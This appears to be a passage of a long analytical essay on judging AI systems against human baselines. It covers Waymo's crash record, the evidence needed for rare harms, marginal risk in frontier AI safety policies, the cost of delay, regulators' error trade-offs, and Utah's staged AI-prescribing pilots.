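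It is possible to work out how bad the worst drivers would have to be for the result to change. Suppose drivers who were impaired or distracted account for a share s of human crashes but for hardly any of the miles. Everyone else then has a crash rate of

4.06 × (1 − s) per million miles

Waymo's rate of 1.28 is lower than this if s is below about 68%. Allowing for chance, the threshold lies between 60% and 75%. If these drivers also covered 5% of the miles, the careful drivers' crashes would be spread over fewer miles and the threshold would rise to about 70%.

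In San Francisco the threshold is only 35%, because Waymo's advantage there was smaller. If impaired or distracted drivers account for 40% of crashes, Waymo did better than careful drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco.

If a drunk driver hits a sober one, police data record a crash for each of them, but only the drunk driver's crash counts toward the share s. The sober driver's crash stays in the careful drivers' total, just as Waymo's total includes crashes that other people cause. This share is hard to measure because drivers do not always admit to looking at a phone, and nobody records how many miles people drive while distracted.

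Waymo has the same problem. In simulated tests, it compares its system with an imaginary driver who is not impaired and has "eyes on the conflict", but it says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such a driver without knowing how far people drive in that state. It can more easily measure its system against human drivers of newer cars, which usually have better safety equipment. In a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than those in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Better cars alone therefore explain little of the gap. Waymo took part in the study, which does not separate careful drivers of new cars from careless ones.

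### The company's own figures

Waymo has driven much further since the Institute's study period ended. By its own count, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports the following reductions compared with average human drivers in the five areas where it operates.

| Type of crash | Reduction reported by Waymo |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
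| Any injury | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The larger mileage makes it possible to answer some questions the Institute had to leave open. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 it would expect from human drivers. In Austin it has now driven 21 million miles and reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The airbag figure suggests that empty cars do not explain most of the difference, since an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is sitting behind it.

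Waymo produced these figures about its own product, although it publishes the data and has described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The main choice to examine is how it calculates the human rate. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 per million miles, while the Institute's is 1.27.

Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and correcting for this multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference between the two baselines. In San Francisco, it raises the Institute's figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Waymo uses crashes from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be in dense areas with more crashes.

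That adjustment is sensible, because a taxi in a busy city centre should be compared with other cars there, not with cars in the suburbs, but it greatly affects the result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. With the Institute's baseline, corrected for unreported crashes, the same Waymo record would be about 64% better. Both figures favour the taxis, but they would have different implications for whether the cars outperform a careful driver.

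Waymo says it decides whether a car is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. The safety case is separate from the comparison with the average driver, and Waymo does not claim that beating that driver makes a car safe enough to release.

### How much evidence rare harms need

The Waymo cars in the Institute's study had no fatal crashes. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 on average in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none. The lack of fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

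By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash (3 divided by the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles) to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. The researchers Kalra and Paddock's better-known figure of 275 million miles corresponds to a lower human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rates differ partly because the Institute counts every driver involved in a fatal crash, so a crash between two cars counts twice, and because it leaves out freeways.

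Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now close to the higher figure, but the calculation requires no fatal crashes in those miles. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries instead of publishing them separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. Its published numbers imply about three crashes in the combined category, against about 58 for human drivers.

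A few fatal crashes could change the conclusion. At the Institute's rate, human drivers would have been in about six over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one, that would show a lower rate at 95% confidence, but two would be too many. At the lower rate of 1.09, even a record with no deaths would not quite show a lower rate at that confidence level.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to compare their rates. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Using injuries to predict deaths assumes that a car that avoids serious injuries also avoids deaths. This is plausible for speeding and drunkenness, which contribute to both, but it might not hold for a fault that human drivers never have.

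The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that separating them would leave too few miles for each. Most of the miles are recent, which helps, but a rare but deadly fault in a new version would hardly change the average before it hurt someone.

The same calculation applies to a hospital, which has far fewer cases. To show at 95% confidence that software causes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases with no fatal mistake. If it also had to determine which deaths the software had caused, checking the cases could cost more than running the software.

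### When nobody knows the right answers

A crash is usually obvious, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when the right answers are unknown. They can be unknown because outcomes are delayed, because checking them costs too much, or because people have trusted the old process for so long that nobody recorded its mistakes.

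A comparison may still be possible, as the screening example shows. Suppose the service gives a biopsy to everyone the AI or the human readers flag. It won't know how many cancers both missed, but it will learn that the AI found 110 cancers that the readers missed and that the readers found 30 that the AI missed.

| Cancers missed by both | AI's miss rate | Readers' miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 12% |
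| 90 | 12% | 20% |
| 400 | 33% | 39% |

The miss rates vary widely, but the AI finds 80 more cancers in every row. The service could therefore apply a comparative standard immediately. If the law instead limited software to missing 10% of cancers, the service would have to wait years to find out whether the AI complied.

The method works only if the service checks patients flagged by the AI as thoroughly as those flagged by the readers. If doctors tended to skip the biopsy when only the AI had flagged a patient, many of the AI's 110 extra cancers would go uncounted. The human figures must also come from the same task as the AI's. The New York hospital study counted injuries from every kind of medical care, so it cannot serve as a baseline for software that reads scans.

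Comparison without right answers also has a drawback. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often test AI against human or automated systems that were never formally certified. Showing that a system is "no worse than baseline" is then reassuring only to the extent that the baseline is good. In the last row of the table, the AI is better than the readers and still misses a third of the cancers. A service that discovered this should probably improve the scans before deciding whether AI or human readers should read them.

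### Marginal risk in frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, often judge a new model by the risk it adds. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define this marginal risk as the difference in risk from a baseline. The baselines they list as in use include human performance, the world as it was in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

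The idea is reasonable for misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack already has search engines, textbooks and existing software, so withholding a model that adds nothing to these would not prevent the attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, but adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare these models with the alternatives.

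*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to make such a comparison. Analysts break a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps. They use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then estimate it again with a model available. The difference is the marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating that difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

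The method does not work for every danger. There is no earlier rate of people losing control of an AI system to compare with, so for that danger developers would need a limit on total risk, as in aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

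### Baselines that move

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. The rule, known as GAMAB from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, according to a description that Williams and colleagues quote. A railway installing a new signalling system therefore cannot use an unusually bad railway as its baseline, and the standard becomes stricter as signalling improves.

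Some frontier developers have rules that can instead loosen when other developers' models become more dangerous. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic's policy at the time said that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. OpenAI's framework allowed something similar, but only if the company announced the change, judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without its model.

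According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different version in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little if an attacker can simply use another company's model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the attacker knows about the less protected model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are no more useful together than separately. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes a second group of users. The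 company would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, and competitors may keep some of that information secret.

Even with perfect information, the risk that the standard permits can rise over time. Suppose every new model may be up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Each release can meet the standard, but the permitted risk is 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after 20. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and calls the practice a "slippery slope". OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows the growth but does not stop it, since the company could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless competitor's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies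 also count the risks they expect from each other's future models, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". Arithmetic supports part of this objection. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one stopped, the chance would fall only to 96%, so each developer could truthfully say that it added about three percentage points. That figure is correct for predicting what would happen if one developer stopped alone, but it is a poor guide to whether that developer is behaving acceptably or to what would happen if all three stopped.

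Some courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five mines, any two of which would have exposed him to enough asbestos to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable anyway.

Developers can avoid much of the slide by keeping the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice between a standard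 fixed at one point in time and marginal risk.

A fixed baseline can also mislead, because once a dangerous capability is freely available, comparing a new model with the world of 2023 exaggerates how much harm a company could prevent by withholding it. A developer can use both baselines, reporting how much the release adds to present risk and how much AI has added altogether since the fixed date. Somebody still has to set a limit on that total.

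## The harm of not using a system

If a hospital turns down scan-reading software, its doctors will go on making all the errors they make without it. Forgone use means the good a system would have done, or the harm it would have prevented, if it had been used. Some people are harmed by a mistake, like the 110 people in the screening example whose cancers the human readers miss and the AI would have found. Others are harmed because they get no service, like the 30 patients a year in the night-time hospitals who die waiting for a radiologist. A comparison of error rates leaves these patients out because nobody misreads their scans.

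Not using a system counts as a harm only if the system exists, somebody would have used it, and the patients would not have got the same help elsewhere. A supplier therefore cannot count lives that its next version might save. If a hospital responds to a ban by hiring a night radiologist, most of the 30 deaths may no longer count either. Any estimate should also subtract the harm the system does. In the screening example, the net figure is 80 cancers, so a supplier who quoted 110 would overstate it by more than a third.

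The total harm from a problem can be larger than the harm an AI system would prevent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes the co-founder of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in the state, as saying that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year. That total includes people who stop taking a drug because of its side effects or price, and a quicker renewal would not help them.

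### Why people overlook it

The people harmed by a decision not to use an AI can't be identified individually. If the screening service turns down the AI, its records will eventually show 200 missed cancers, but not which 110 the AI would have found, because the AI never read the scans. If the service adopts the AI, a patient whose cancer the AI misses can learn that software read her scan, and she can sue or talk to a reporter.

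*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a reason to delay new drugs. Newspapers write about people killed by a drug the agency should have refused, while those who die for lack of a good drug go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". This is a plausible account of officials' incentives, but it does not show that the FDA is too strict, because drug companies and patients' groups press it to approve drugs.

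Researchers can use a trial to count some of the people harmed by not having a system. If half the patients get the system and half do not, the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows how many people its absence harms, but not which ones.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known attempt to count such victims concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), of the American research institute RAND, compared letting Americans buy the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran a model for 500 possible futures, using eight variables, including how fast the cars improve and how fast people switch to them. In the long term, waiting never saved lives, and the number of extra deaths it caused ranged from about zero to more than half a million.

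RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of futures in detail.

| | Sell when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

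deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of the miles would save 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 26,640. Selling the cars early therefore saves few lives at first but many more decades later, because the cars are already common by the time they are very safe.

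Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars improve faster when people use them, since their software learns from the miles they drive. In the next table, the cars instead improve at the same pace whether or not anyone can buy them. The table uses the simplified formula, with deaths fixed at 37,000 a year. As in RAND's example, cars sold from 2020 take 40 years to account for 80% of miles driven, while nearly perfect cars take 30 years because buyers trust them more.

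| Year the cars become 90% safer | Lives saved by 2070 if sold from 2020 | Lives saved by 2070 if sold only once 90% safer | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 797,000 | 799,000 | None |
| 2035 | 777,000 | 533,000 | 244,000 |
| 2040 | 760,000 | 400,000 | 360,000 |

If sales bring the date of near-perfection forward from 2040 to 2035, as in RAND's example, the number of lives lost by waiting rises only from 360,000 to 377,000. (RAND's own totals are higher because it assumes that people will drive more, but the ratio between the two policies is the same, about 1.9 to 1.) So faster learning directly saves comparatively few lives. It matters because cars that cannot improve without wide use will take a long time to become nearly perfect, and the number of lives lost depends largely on the length of the wait. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could save as many lives as early use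 only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible.

The result also assumes that a regulator can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to do this before the cars were in wide use. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. It says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

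### What has happened since 2017

Self-driving cars did not arrive on the schedule in RAND's example. In 2020 nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision, and no regulator was blocking one. Caution therefore did not cause the deaths that such cars would have prevented in those years. Driverless travel grew as a taxi service instead, and it is still small. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are about 0.1% of the 222 billion miles that people drove in the Insurance Institute's comparison.

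Waymo's record is some evidence against the view that large safety gains need wide use. By the Institute's count, its cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over their first 50 million miles, with a small fleet in four cities. That is not far from the 75% required by one of RAND's stricter policies, although RAND's model counts deaths and the Institute counted crashes. But those miles were also a kind of use, since the cars drove on public streets, often with passengers. Waymo ran a limited service and expanded it as its record grew, and a choice between early and late sales to the public leaves out that option.

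Kalra herself raised the strongest practical worry about the early release of self-driving cars, which is that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She concluded that the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

Waymo's rival Cruise suffered such a backlash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024. The backlash ended Cruise's service, but Waymo kept operating and expanded. A crash that killed several people might have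 done more damage to the technology.

The danger of a backlash is a reason for a short wait but not for a very long one. Suppose early release carries a one in ten chance of a disaster that keeps the cars off the market for 20 years. In the simplified model, that risk leads to about 36,000 deaths on average, a tenth as many as deliberately waiting 20 years.

Lower speed limits, safer junctions and more buses could also save lives sooner than driverless cars, using methods that already work. This is a good argument against spending public money on the cars but a weaker one for banning them, because a city can both lower its speed limits and license driverless taxis. The two compete if officials use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse not to fix a dangerous road. Other safety measures do reduce the harm of forgone use. If they halved road deaths and driverless cars kept the same relative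 advantage, every figure in the second table would halve.

### A regulator's two mistakes

A regulator can approve something that does harm or refuse something that would have helped. Drug agencies trade one mistake against the other whenever they decide how much evidence to demand. Even a useless drug will sometimes look good in a trial by luck, and the conventional threshold allows it to pass 2.5% of the time. A stricter threshold stops more useless drugs but also fails more good ones, unless the company enrols more patients, which takes time and money.

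The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose half of all drugs in trials work, and each trial is large enough that a working drug passes the conventional threshold 80% of the time. The threshold with the lowest expected harm is then as follows.

| Relative harm of the two mistakes | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of refusing a good drug |
|---|---|---|
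| Wrong approval is 10 times as bad | 1.3% | 28% |
| Wrong approval is 4.8 times as bad | 2.5% | 20% |
| Both are equally bad | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong refusal is 10 times as bad | 28% | 1.3% |

Under these assumptions, an agency that uses 2.5% for every disease treats a wrong approval as nearly five times as bad as a wrong refusal, whether the disease is a rash or a fatal cancer.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) made this calculation with estimates for real diseases. They weighted the two mistakes using a study of how much harm each disease does in the United States, then found the threshold with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, their example of a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly,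 it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

The difference makes sense because a dying patient with no other treatment loses little by taking a useless drug, but loses a great deal if the agency refuses one that works. For a patient with a milder disease, the side effects of a useless drug matter more. FEE praised an earlier version of the analysis and called the FDA "far too conservative". The published figures support that criticism for pancreatic cancer, but suggest that the conventional threshold is too lenient for prostate cancer.

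The exact thresholds depend on assumptions that doctors could dispute, such as what share of the drugs in trials work. If only a quarter did, the 28% in the last row of the invented table would fall to 17%. Companies might also bring weaker drugs to trial if they knew the threshold was easier to pass.

The same reasoning applies to medical software. A hospital with no radiologist at night is in a similar position to a patient with no other treatment, so it could reasonably accept software on less evidence than a clinic where specialists read every scan. A regulator who demands the same evidence for both will probably be too strict with the hospital or too lenient with the clinic.

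Mistaken refusals are also harder to discover than mistaken approvals. If a regulator wrongly approves a system, patients may complain and hospitals can compare their records. A system that nobody uses generates no such evidence, so a mistaken refusal can go unnoticed for years.

### Causing harm and allowing it

These calculations treat a death caused by a system's error as no worse than a death that the system would have prevented. The supporters of precaution who think it worse to do harm than to fail to prevent it would object. Their argument for refusal runs as follows:

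1. Causing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm to happen.
2. Whoever releases a system causes the harm its errors do.
3. Whoever refuses it only allows the harm it would have prevented.
4. Therefore, refusing the system can be right even if releasing it would leave fewer people harmed.

Whether the difference between causing and allowing harm justifies refusing an AI system depends on how much worse causing harm is. In the screening example, the AI would add 40 units of harm, from newly missed cancers and extra false recalls, and prevent 110. Refusal is the better choice only if causing a unit of harm is more than 2.75 times as bad as allowing one, so someone who thinks it is twice as bad should still use the AI.

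The claim that releasing a system causes the harm of its errors is a stronger argument against driverless cars than against software that reads scans. A driverless car that hits a cyclist causes his injuries, while software that misses a tumour has only failed to catch it, as a radiologist might. Still, a screening service that replaces its radiologists with the software takes protection away from the 30 people whose cancers the radiologists would have found. That is closer to causing harm than never having offered them screening.

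Steel, citing the philosopher Christian Munthe, answers that a ban is itself an act. This reverses the argument, because the duty not to cause harm now counts against the ban. The government's reason for the ban, protecting the public, falls under the duty to do good, which the argument treats as weaker.

A ban stops a hospital that was ready to help patients, so it does more than leave them as they were, which is all a defender could say it does. Similarly, a person who holds back a lifeguard does more than decline to attempt a rescue. Steel's reply seems right about bans and also about approval systems like the FDA's, since the state enforces the prohibition on a new drug until the agency lifts it.

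The reply does not cover a company that decides not to release its own system. The company does not stop anyone else from helping, so it is like the bystander who stays out of the water. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, the company may give more weight to the harm its product would cause than to the harm it would prevent. Few people think a company wrongs everyone its unreleased products could have helped.

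The company's position changes if it withdraws a system that patients already depend on, because they may have given up other care. It also changes if the company uses a patent to stop others from building the system, which has much the same effect as a ban. Even a company that does neither should count the harm to patients who go without the system as a reason to release it, because a right to withhold the system does not make that harm less serious.

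### Release in stages

Regulators often have options between releasing a system to everyone and refusing it. Suppose 100,000 patients a year could use a new system, and 10% of them currently suffer a serious complication. A regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the system would reduce that rate to 8%, and a 40% chance that it would raise the rate to 14%. She could refuse the system, release it to everyone for a year, or let one patient in ten use it for three months and then decide.

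| Policy | If the system helps (60%) | If the system harms (40%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No change | No change | No change |
| Release to everyone | 2,000 fewer complications | 4,000 more | 400 more |
| Three-month first stage, then decide | 1,550 fewer | 100 more | 890 fewer |

If she had to choose between refusal and full release, she should refuse. Releasing the system in stages is better than either because the first stage exposes only 2,500 people and shows whether the system helps or harms. About 200 of them would have complications if it helped and 350 if it harmed, a difference too large to be due to chance. Staging also does some harm by delaying use, since a helpful system would have prevented another 450 complications if everyone had used it from the start.

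The regulator could instead release the system to everyone and stop after three months if it did harm. That would prevent 800 complications on average, nearly as many as the staged release. But with every patient using the system, she would have no one to compare them with, so she might not notice any harm.

### The Utah pilots

Utah is releasing medical AI in this way. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive particular rules for one company so that the state can collect evidence before changing the rules for everyone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels without the patient seeing a doctor. Doctronic's earlier pilot covers only prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial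 Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages of that earlier pilot.

| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| The AI prescribes and doctors review afterwards | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Next 1,000 patients, every decision |
| Doctors review a sample | Weekly | Monthly, 5% to 10% of renewals |

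The stages limit how many people an undetected fault can affect, and other rules limit how badly it can hurt them. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must turn away or refer children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. These limits matter because the stages are small. By the rule of three, if 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. Such rates may be tolerable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

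Doctronic's original list of medicines included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Under the original agreement, its AI could move to the second stage after 250 cases in total, even if most of them were for allergy tablets. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. One advantage of the staged release was that the state could correct part of the plan without cancelling the rest.

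### What a stage must measure

Utah relies heavily on how often doctors agree with the AI. Its general rules for pilots like Nolla's require at least 95% agreement before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the pilot, and Doctronic reports 97%. A hundred cases are too few to test this standard well, because an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95%. Over 500 cases, that chance falls below 1%.

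An AI's rate of agreement with clinicians is also different from how often it is right. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases, co-written by the company's staff. Where the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses, expert reviewers preferred the AI's work in 36.1% of cases. A stage should therefore have independent doctors judge each disagreement, without knowing which answer came from the AI, and rate how much harm the wrong answer could do.

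Doctors and AI can also agree and both be wrong because they lack the same information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports researchers' criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests, and that no public document shows the AI can see the results. Under the agreement, the AI asks patients about their tests, but a patient may not remember or understand a result. If the reviewing doctor sees only what the AI collected, a high rate of agreement between them will not reveal this problem, but checking a sample of renewals against patients' full medical records would.

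Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and that its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. The rate is about 0.6% if doctors reviewed all 2,317 requests, but over 2% if they reviewed only those the AI completed. Neither figure shows whether the AI is worse than the ordinary process, because nobody has reported how often two doctors would object to a renewal that another doctor had signed.

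A staged deployment should also measure benefits from the start. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had no robust evidence on benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Putting safety first is understandable, but the state then has to decide whether to continue the pilot before it knows what patients would lose if the pilot stopped. The need may be large. Doctronic said in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that some counties have none.

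The most useful measure would be how many days patients go without their medicine. The state could open the service in some counties a few months before others and compare them. It should also follow up with the patients behind the more than 1,700 requests that the AI did not complete. If they soon saw a doctor, the referrals worked as intended, but if they gave up, the pilot may have helped mainly the people who needed it least.

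### What should stop a stage

The people running a stage should decide in advance what would stop it, because a company that has paid for a pilot will find reasons to continue. In Utah, an AI that misses the agreement target cannot advance to the next stage. A severe injury, a critical failure or a data breach must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription in advance.

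Pausing an AI prescription-renewal service is a sensible response to a single bad event, because patients can still get their medicine while somebody investigates. Ending a large service permanently after one severe injury would apply a zero-error standard. For that decision, the state needs a threshold based on the rate of severe injuries from ordinary renewals. If that rate were one in 1,000, an equally safe AI would lead to about five severe injuries in 5,000 renewals. Ten or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so ten would be a reasonable point at which to end the service.

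Utah does apply a zero-error standard to one type of failure. To advance, an AI must not have missed a single "hard stop", a fixed rule such as not prescribing to a pregnant woman. This is as reasonable as the shop's limit on refunds, and a miss would suggest a fault that the company can repair.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a good reason at the time, but it will no longer apply once the AI prescribes without prior approval.

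Each stage also needs a deadline. In the first stage, doctors approve every prescription, so the AI saves them little work, and keeping a good system there for years loses most of its benefit. Utah's pilots last up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each, so the state has to revisit the decision regularly.

Staged release works best if harm appears quickly and someone can undo it. A rash from an acne cream appears within weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to reverse. A small first stage offers little protection if the harm takes ten years to appear, or if a single failure can hurt people far outside the pilot.

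## Why an equal error rate may not be equally acceptable

The comparative standard also rests on the doubtful premise that a system is acceptable if its expected harm is no greater than the baseline's. Critics reply that machine errors can differ from human errors in ways that total expected harm does not reflect. They may happen everywhere at once, hurt people who would otherwise have been safe, or leave nobody to hold responsible. Such a difference might justify a ban, or only a requirement that the system beat the baseline by some margin, or a safeguard that changes how people use it.

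### One fault at a thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software, and each hospital has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious failure. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same software, which has a 1% chance per year of failing at all of them at once.

| | 1,000 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
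| Typical year | 4 to 17 hospitals fail | No hospital fails |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

If each failure does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the expected harm is equal, and only a special aversion to disasters favours the separate systems. But failures that happen together often do more harm. Suppose emergency staff can cover for 50 failed hospitals at once. With separate systems, they can almost always cope. With the shared system, there is a 1% chance each year that 950 hospitals have no cover, an average of 9.5 uncovered failures per year. An analyst who assumed that the severity of a failure was fixed would miss this difference, so part of the objection is that expected harm has been miscalculated.

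A shared system's record is also harder to interpret. If the only possible failure is one that hits every hospital at once, ten years without a failure at 1,000 hospitals amounts to ten tests, and the true yearly failure rate could be as high as 26%. If the hospitals could only fail independently, the same record would count as 10,000 tests, which by the rule of three would put the yearly failure rate below 0.03%.

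Safeguards are a better response to these problems than a ban. Dividing the hospitals between two independent suppliers makes a total collapse very unlikely, but it only reduces the average number of uncovered failures from 9.5 to 9.0, because 500 failures still overwhelm the emergency staff. Installing each update at 50 hospitals first would help more, if the faults come from updates and show up quickly. A much stricter limit on the shared failure rate would also help, but no hospital could wait long enough to confirm that the software met it.

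Human errors are also correlated to some extent. Radiologists who trained from the same textbook may all overlook the same unusual tumour, and a fair comparison would account for such shared errors.

### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The new software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, all 3,067 recalled cars had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

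Because the cars share software, Waymo could also fix the fault quickly. It identified the first known incident on 22 September and had updated every car by 17 November, eight weeks later. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. The company's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

But a repair sent to every car can still fail to solve the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came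 After the Software Fix* (2026).

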